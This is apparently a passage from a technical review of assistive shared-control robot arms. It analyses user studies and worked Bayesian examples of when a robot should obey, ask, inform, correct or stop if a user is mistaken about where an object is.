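Trust in the robot rose less reliably than alignment. Only sparse visual feedback increased trust significantly compared with assistance alone, and it did so only in sorting, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. In shelving, the same feedback raised average trust by nearly as much, from 4.40 to 5.28, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect on trust may therefore differ less between the two tasks than the significance tests suggest.

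Such a display could reveal a user's false belief by accident. If the user steers toward a mug's old place and the screen draws a box around the bowl that now stands there, the user may notice the mistake. If the robot correctly infers that the user wants the mug, the box shows where the mug is now. Hearing the word "mug" would be less useful in that case, because the user would know that the robot had understood but not where the mug was, and could keep steering to the wrong place.

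### Motion that gives the guess away

The arm's own movement can also show which object the robot has inferred, so that the user doesn't have to look at a screen. Liu and colleagues have the robot choose the action *a* with the highest score:

$$\lambda \log \frac{P(a \mid s, g^*)}{\max_{g \neq g^*} P(a \mid s, g)} \;-\; \text{distance to } g^* \text{ after the step}$$

Here *g*\* is the inferred goal, *s* is the situation, and *P* is the probability that a noisily rational user with a given goal would make the movement. The weight λ sets how much clarity counts. Suppose the robot has inferred that the user wants a tissue rather than the cup beside it. A direct step would leave the hand 20 cm from the tissue, and a user who wants the tissue is 1.1 times as likely to make it as one who wants the cup. For a step that swings away from the cup, that ratio is 2, but the hand would end up 20.3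 cm from the tissue. With λ = 1 and distances in centimetres, the scores are about −19.9 and −19.6, so the robot takes the clearer step.

Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants felt understood in 38 percent of trials and named the inferred target correctly in 54 percent, hardly better than guessing. Both figures rose to 96 percent with a medium weight on clarity and 99 percent with a high weight. Participants rated collaboration about the same at both weights, but some found the robot too assertive at the high weight.

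Fifteen people then used a real robot arm. The clearer movements reduced their joystick input by 27 percent and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10. Each reach took 12 percent longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The reduced input is probably worth the extra time for someone who finds each command tiring.

Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that its mistake might be easier to see in such cases but harder to overcome, because the robot has more control when it is confident and close to the inferred goal. Their robot also takes over completely when the user lets go of the joystick. That works if the user let go because the movement looks right, but a user who stopped to think would also lose control.

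### One afternoon and every day

Speed, effort, trust, preference and the feeling of control don't reliably improve together. People tended to prefer blending to the faster hindsight optimization, and they had the least trust in the robot that always reached the "better" bottle. The same assistance can therefore look like a success or a failure if a study reports only one of these measures.

The mix may also differ between volunteers and people who need a robot to eat. In Zhou and colleagues' study, none of the 13 able-bodied people who used the real arm ranked unassisted control first, but the experienced user with quadriplegia did. He is only one person, but *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference among ten wheelchair users who were new to robot arms. Participants made popcorn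 with an arm, first with software doing the fine movements and then with the joystick alone. Seven of the ten preferred the joystick, even though it took 940 seconds on average, compared with 328 with the software, and needed about ten times as many mode switches. When told that they could ask the robot to take over, one participant replied, "I'm not a coward". The main reason for preferring the joystick was that it made participants feel independent.

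Styler and colleagues recruited these participants at a sports event for veterans, which probably attracted unusually self-reliant people. The participants also had better use of their arms than most owners of such robots. A short trial may favour control that is satisfying to master, whereas speed might matter more over months of use. The researchers cite an expert owner of a robot arm who can take up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to their mouth.

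### Participants who were right about the scene

None of these experiments gave participants a false belief about the scene. The objects were in plain view, and any prediction that could be wrong was the robot's. Participants were therefore judging the loss of control in situations where they knew where things were. Wheelchair users' frustration with chairs that stop for obstacles is closer to the case of a mistaken user, since some of those users may not have seen the obstacle.

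Some errors were not induced by the experimenters. Several manual users in Kim and colleagues' study confused two ways of rotating the hand, so they took longer and issued more commands, but they had no assistance that could have corrected them. In the last part of the popcorn study, participants could hand over control to a researcher who acted as the robot. Three did so because the arm blocked their view or they couldn't judge distances. Four asked for information, such as how close the gripper was or whether the lid was centred over the jug.

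Unlike those participants, who knew what they couldn't see, a person who doesn't realize their belief is false has no reason to ask a question or turn up the assistance. If anything, someone who is sure the mug is on the left would turn the assistance down when the arm started moving right. Letting users set the level respects their preferences, but it gives the least protection to users who are confident and mistaken.

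A study of mistaken users would also have to choose when to ask about control. A user who still believes the mug is on the left would probably report little control as the robot arm turns right. After seeing the mug in the robot's hand, the same user might report much more, since Oishi and colleagues found that success makes people feel they were in control all along. A questionnaire at the end of the trial would miss the earlier feeling, which is what leads users to fight the robot.

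## One mistaken command under each scheme

Few experiments have tested users who are wrong about the scene, so this section compares the schemes using an invented example. A glass stands on the left of a table and a mug on the right. The user wants the mug, believes it is on the left and pushes the joystick left. The robot sees both objects correctly and initially assigns the two goals equal probability. It also assumes a 0.9 probability that people push toward where they believe their target is, and a 0.1 probability that they push the other way.

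### Pushes that fit two explanations

Ordinary goal inference assumes the user knows where both objects are. One push to the left raises the probability that the glass is the goal to 0.90, and a second raises it to 0.988.

Now let the robot allow a 20 percent chance that the user has the positions reversed and will keep them reversed. An informed user who wants the glass starts with a probability of 0.4 and a mistaken user who wants the mug with 0.1. Both push left with a probability of 0.9. An informed user who wants the mug (0.4) and a mistaken one who wants the glass (0.1) push left with a probability of only 0.1. After one push,

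$$P(\text{glass}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.74$$

| Pushes to the left | User is never mistaken | 20% chance of a lasting mix-up | 20% chance of a new mix-up at each push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.793 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.958 |

If the mix-up lasts, the probability of the glass never exceeds 0.8. The pushes soon rule out anyone who would have pushed to the right, but the informed user who wants the glass stays four times as likely as the mistaken user who wants the mug, because the two behave identically. The probability that the user is mistaken stays at 20 percent, however many times the user pushes.

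In the last column, the robot treats false beliefs as extra noise. It is more cautious after one push, but it still becomes nearly certain that the goal is the glass.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a general version of this calculation. Each hypothesis specifies what a person values, what they believe, how heavily they discount later rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how noisy their choices are. Bayes' rule then compares the hypotheses by how well they predict the person's actions.

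In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. They may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the short route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop along the way was closed. The walk is evidence that they like noodles if they probably thought the noodle shop was open, but not if they knew it was closed. Forty people wrote their own explanations of this walk, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the model ranked highest. Both people and the model rated a false belief as more plausible than a plan to avoid temptation.

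Those people could see the complete walk, including the part after the closed shop, but a robot has to choose its movement before the hand arrives anywhere. Evans and colleagues warn that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

More actions don't necessarily help. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into behavior. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because every reward and planner can be replaced by the opposite reward and a reversed planner that together are about equally simple.

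They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. If Alice wants the money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has judged from his confidence that he will probably win. She makes the same call in both cases, just as a user might give the same push because they want the glass or because they want the mug and are wrong about where it is.

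The robot can therefore use joint inference only if a designer supplies assumptions that it can't test from the commands, such as the 20 percent. Reddy and colleagues needed training tasks with known rewards for the same reason.

Some mistakes are easier to distinguish by the commands that follow them. A user who knows where the mug is but mixes up the joystick directions will see the hand move away from the mug and probably change direction. A slip, which Gopinath and colleagues model separately from the user's intention, is unlikely to happen three times in a row. A user who has the objects reversed sees the hand move as expected and keeps pushing.

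The closest figure for how often users have such false beliefs comes from software. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 47 percent of users' instructions to coding agents are incomplete or incorrect, and that the agents recognize the problem and adapt in only 19.1 percent of those cases. "Incomplete" covers much more than false beliefs, so the 47 percent is a poor estimate of how often people are wrong about where a mug is. The paper's tests of language models are more useful here. The models usually proposed better solutions when told to infer the user's beliefs and use them in the same answer than when asked for the solution alone. For a shared arm, this suggests that estimating the user's beliefs helps little unless the rule that moves the arm uses the estimate.

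### What a question is worth

Suppose a wrong grasp carries a penalty of 10 and a question that settles the matter carries a penalty of 1. After several pushes, the probability that the user is mixed up is still 0.2, so going left has an expected penalty of 2 and asking is better. A robot that uses ordinary inference calculates an expected penalty of only 0.12 for going left after two pushes, so it doesn't ask.

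With these costs, the robot should ask when the chance that the user is mistaken is between 10 and 90 percent. Below 10 percent, it should go left without asking, and above 90 percent it should go right. If the glass held cleaning fluid and a wrong grasp cost 100, the robot should ask even if the chance were 2 percent.

The robot's question has to distinguish the informed user from the mistaken one. "Do you want the mug or the glass?" does this, but both users would answer yes to "Shall I go left?" The robot also has to register the answer correctly. If it gets one answer in ten wrong, perhaps because a sip-and-puff switch registers a soft puff as a hard one, wrong grasps add an expected loss of 1 to the loss of 1 from asking, and asking is no longer better than going left.

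A robot using hindsight optimization never asks the user, because the method assumes the goal is about to become known anyway. Javdani and colleagues relied on users' commands to reveal the goal, but in this example the commands give almost no information about it after the second push. If their robot allowed for the mix-up and also controlled the gripper, it might hover above the glass indefinitely, because closing the hand would have an expected cost of 2 and waiting one more step would always appear to have a lower one.

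A robot can also gather information by moving. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers toward situations where the person's next action will reveal the most about their goal. This doesn't work for the mix-up, because an informed user who wants the glass and a mistaken user who wants the mug would both push left from any point between the objects. A movement would help only if it changed what the user noticed, for example by bringing the hand next to the mug. The paper proposes combining information-gathering movements with language in future systems.

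How valuable a question looks also depends on the measure. *PACT* (2026), a work on robots that ask questions while helping with tasks, scores them by

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

If each command counts as one step, a robot that always follows the left push is right 80 percent of the time and scores 0.8. A robot that always asks is right every time but scores 0.5. By this measure the robot that never asks is better, even though asking halves the expected loss. Another question raises the score only if its chance of turning wrong assistance into right assistance is higher than the current score, and here that chance is 0.2. The measure treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for fetching the wrong spoon but not for grasping a glass of cleaning fluid.

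### The same push without the glass

If the glass is removed, the mug on the right is the only object. The user still believes the mug is on the left and pushes left. Only this mistaken belief explains the command, since there is no object on the left.

Ordinary inference can't use this clue, because the mug is the only goal on its list. Three pushes to the left would have a probability of only 0.001 if the user wanted the mug and knew where it was. With one object removed, a robot that also considers whether the user is mistaken can compare the two explanations and detect a mistake it couldn't detect before. If it starts with a 0.20 probability that the user is mistaken, that probability rises to 0.69 after one push and 0.95 after two.

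The robot can be this confident only if it is sure that the user couldn't want anything else on the left. Suppose it allows a 5 percent chance that the user wants something there that isn't on its list, such as to wipe up a spill, and divides the other 95 percent as before. The probability of a false belief then levels off at about 79 percent, and that of the unlisted goal at about 21 percent. Further pushes can't separate these two explanations either, and at 79 percent the robot should still ask before overriding the user.

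### What each scheme does

The schemes would treat the user as follows, assuming that the robot's own records are correct:

| Scheme | Glass on the left | Nothing on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Literal obedience | Goes to the glass | Goes to the empty spot |
| Policy blending with distance-based confidence | Helps more and more as the hand nears the glass | Stops helping as the hand moves away from the mug |
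| Hindsight optimization | Pulls toward the glass | Keeps pulling toward the mug, against the user |
| Obstacle avoidance, as on wheelchairs | Doesn't intervene if the way is clear | Doesn't intervene if the way is clear |
| Mutual adaptation | Tries to lead the user to the mug only if it already rates the mug as better | Copies the user's pushes |
| Acting on the movement the user expected | Moves left | Moves left |
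| Changing the display | Shows the mug on the right, if the user relies on a screen | Shows the mug on the right, if the user relies on a screen |
| Checking whether any known goal fits | Helps toward the glass | Returns control and may ask for a demonstration |
| Goals from a language model | Adds a little help toward the glass | Gives no help, or helps with a newly proposed goal on the left |
| Model reconciliation | Explains if the user asks | Explains if the user asks |
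| Tracking what the user has seen | Tells the user where the mug is, if they missed the change | Tells the user where the mug is, if they missed the change |
| Joint inference with questions | Asks which object the user wants | Asks, or tells the user where the mug is |

When the glass is there, most schemes that steer the arm take the user to it, and the schemes that help more do so sooner. The language-model method by Fu and colleagues does the least to speed the user toward the wrong object, because the robot's share of control never exceeds a tenth.

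Without the glass, hindsight optimization is the only steering scheme that keeps working toward the mug. It does so without detecting the mistake, and it would oppose a user who wanted to wipe the table just as strongly.

The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* copies the user's commands when it is confident that they both have the same goal. When the mug is the only object on the table, the robot has to conclude that they agree on it, so it follows the user away from the mug. The model is designed for choices between goals and doesn't detect a disagreement about where a goal is.

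The model reconciliation system by Besch and colleagues would give an unhelpful first answer. If the user reaches the empty spot and asks, "Why can't you grasp the mug?", the robot would treat the question as a false alarm and answer that it can, without telling the user that the mug is on the right.

### Comply, correct, inform or stop

If the mistake is easy to undo, the robot should comply. If the glass were a plastic cup, a wrong grasp might have a cost of 1 instead of 10. Going left would then have an expected cost of 0.2, much less than asking a question would. The user would also see the cup in the robot's hand and learn where things are. *MindHelper*'s rule that a robot should stay silent until a false belief blocks the task makes sense in this kind of situation. But how easy a mistake is to undo depends on the interface, since going back for the mug could take someone with a sip-and-puff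 switch dozens of breaths.

Reaching is usually reversible even when grasping isn't, so the robot can follow the pushes until the hand is just short of the glass and then decide whether to ask. By then, some mistaken users will have noticed the glass and turned around. If half of them do, the chance that a user who is still pushing left is mistaken falls from 20 to 11 percent, and asking is only just worthwhile. Waiting reduces the number of questions, but mistaken users waste time reaching toward the glass.

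Telling the user where the mug is can be better than asking, because it doesn't require an answer. If the robot says, "The mug is on your right", and nine out of ten mistaken users believe it, most people who wanted the mug will now push right, so the joystick becomes informative again. If the user still pushes left, the probability that they want the glass rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and with more left pushes it approaches 0.98. About 2 percent of all users would still end up with the wrong object, for an expected loss of 0.2, so the message is better than the question if sending it adds a loss of less than 0.8. The message only works if the user can hear and understand it and has enough time to react.

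A robot should correct the movement first and explain afterwards when waiting for the user would cause harm, as when a wheelchair is rolling toward a box. Correcting first can also be right in a tabletop task, but only if the robot has strong evidence of a mistake besides the user's pushes. Suppose the robot saw someone swap the mug and the glass while the user was out of the room, and estimates a 95 percent chance of a mix-up. After several pushes to the left, going right has an expected loss of 0.5, half that of asking a question.

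*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* describes how a robot could gather such evidence. Its system records only whether an object was in the person's view, but the researchers suggest replacing this yes-or-no record with a confidence value based on the viewing angle or how long the object was visible. That would let the robot estimate how likely each user is to have a false belief about each object, instead of assuming a fixed 20 percent.

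The 0.5 figure doesn't account for the user fighting the correction. Correction is hardest to justify when the robot's record is as likely to be wrong as the user's memory. If nothing is on the left and the user wants the mug, such a robot would have only an even chance of being right to turn the arm around.

Stopping makes sense before an irreversible action when the robot can't tell whether it or the user is wrong, or when the user can't answer in time. An arm that pauses above a counter with a hot pan can still carry out the command or abandon it. But stopping isn't always safe. A wheelchair that stops in the middle of a road puts its driver in danger, and it would be better to continue slowly to the other side.

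When a machine stops, its user also needs another way to proceed. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, describes a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. An arm that stops short of the glass and offers the mug is like the robot that offers to fetch a dolly. If the arm just stops, a mistaken user may think it has broken down.

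### The case for obeying the literal command

The calculations that favor asking or correcting all depend on numbers that a designer had to choose. A robot that goes where the user steers needs none of these numbers, and it can't be wrong about what the user believes because it doesn't estimate it.

The example also shows how hard it is for users to prove they know what they are doing. Someone who really wants the glass can push left a hundred times, and the robot will still put the chance of a mix-up at 20 percent. A user who can't speak may have no way to lower that estimate. If the designer had set the estimate at 95 percent, the robot would take this user to the mug every time and attribute each protest to the false belief.

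Armstrong and Mindermann draw the general conclusion that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". In their formal model, a robot overrides a person when it puts them in a situation where their behavior serves their own wishes badly. It also overrides them by leaving them less than fully rational when it could have changed that. The model therefore lacks the neutral point that obedience provides, at which a helpful robot would stop interfering. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't yet represent self-determination.

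Milli and colleagues found that robots are worse at overriding people when their model of what people care about is incomplete. A robot without the concept of a favorite glass will tend to mistake a user's preference for that glass for confusion about the mug. In their simulations, robots that also considered things people didn't care about obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than robots that obeyed blindly.

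Obedience also makes it easier for users to correct themselves. When the arm goes exactly where they push, they can infer from a wrong result that they were wrong about something. If the robot quietly changes some commands, an unexpected result might come from the user's mistake or from the robot, and it is hard to learn from either. Users seem to notice this loss. In *Assistron* (2026), participants found shared control quicker and easier than a plain joystick and were more willing to use it again, but they trusted it less.

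These are good arguments against silent correction but much weaker ones against speaking, since a robot can say that the mug is on the right and then go wherever the user steers. They are also weak when the harm is irreversible, because a user who puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove discovers the mistake too late to save the bowl. Milli and colleagues don't defend unconditional obedience either. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

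"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a test for when a robot should simply follow orders. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether preferences inferred from that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If the answer is often no, its model of what people care about is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with incomplete models and didn't hurt the others. But the test can't detect that the user has a false belief. With the glass on the table, every push to the left fits a wish for the glass, so the robot passes the test and trusts its wrong inference. With the glass gone, the robot can't explain the same pushes, and if that happened often, it would conclude that it should follow the user to the empty spot.
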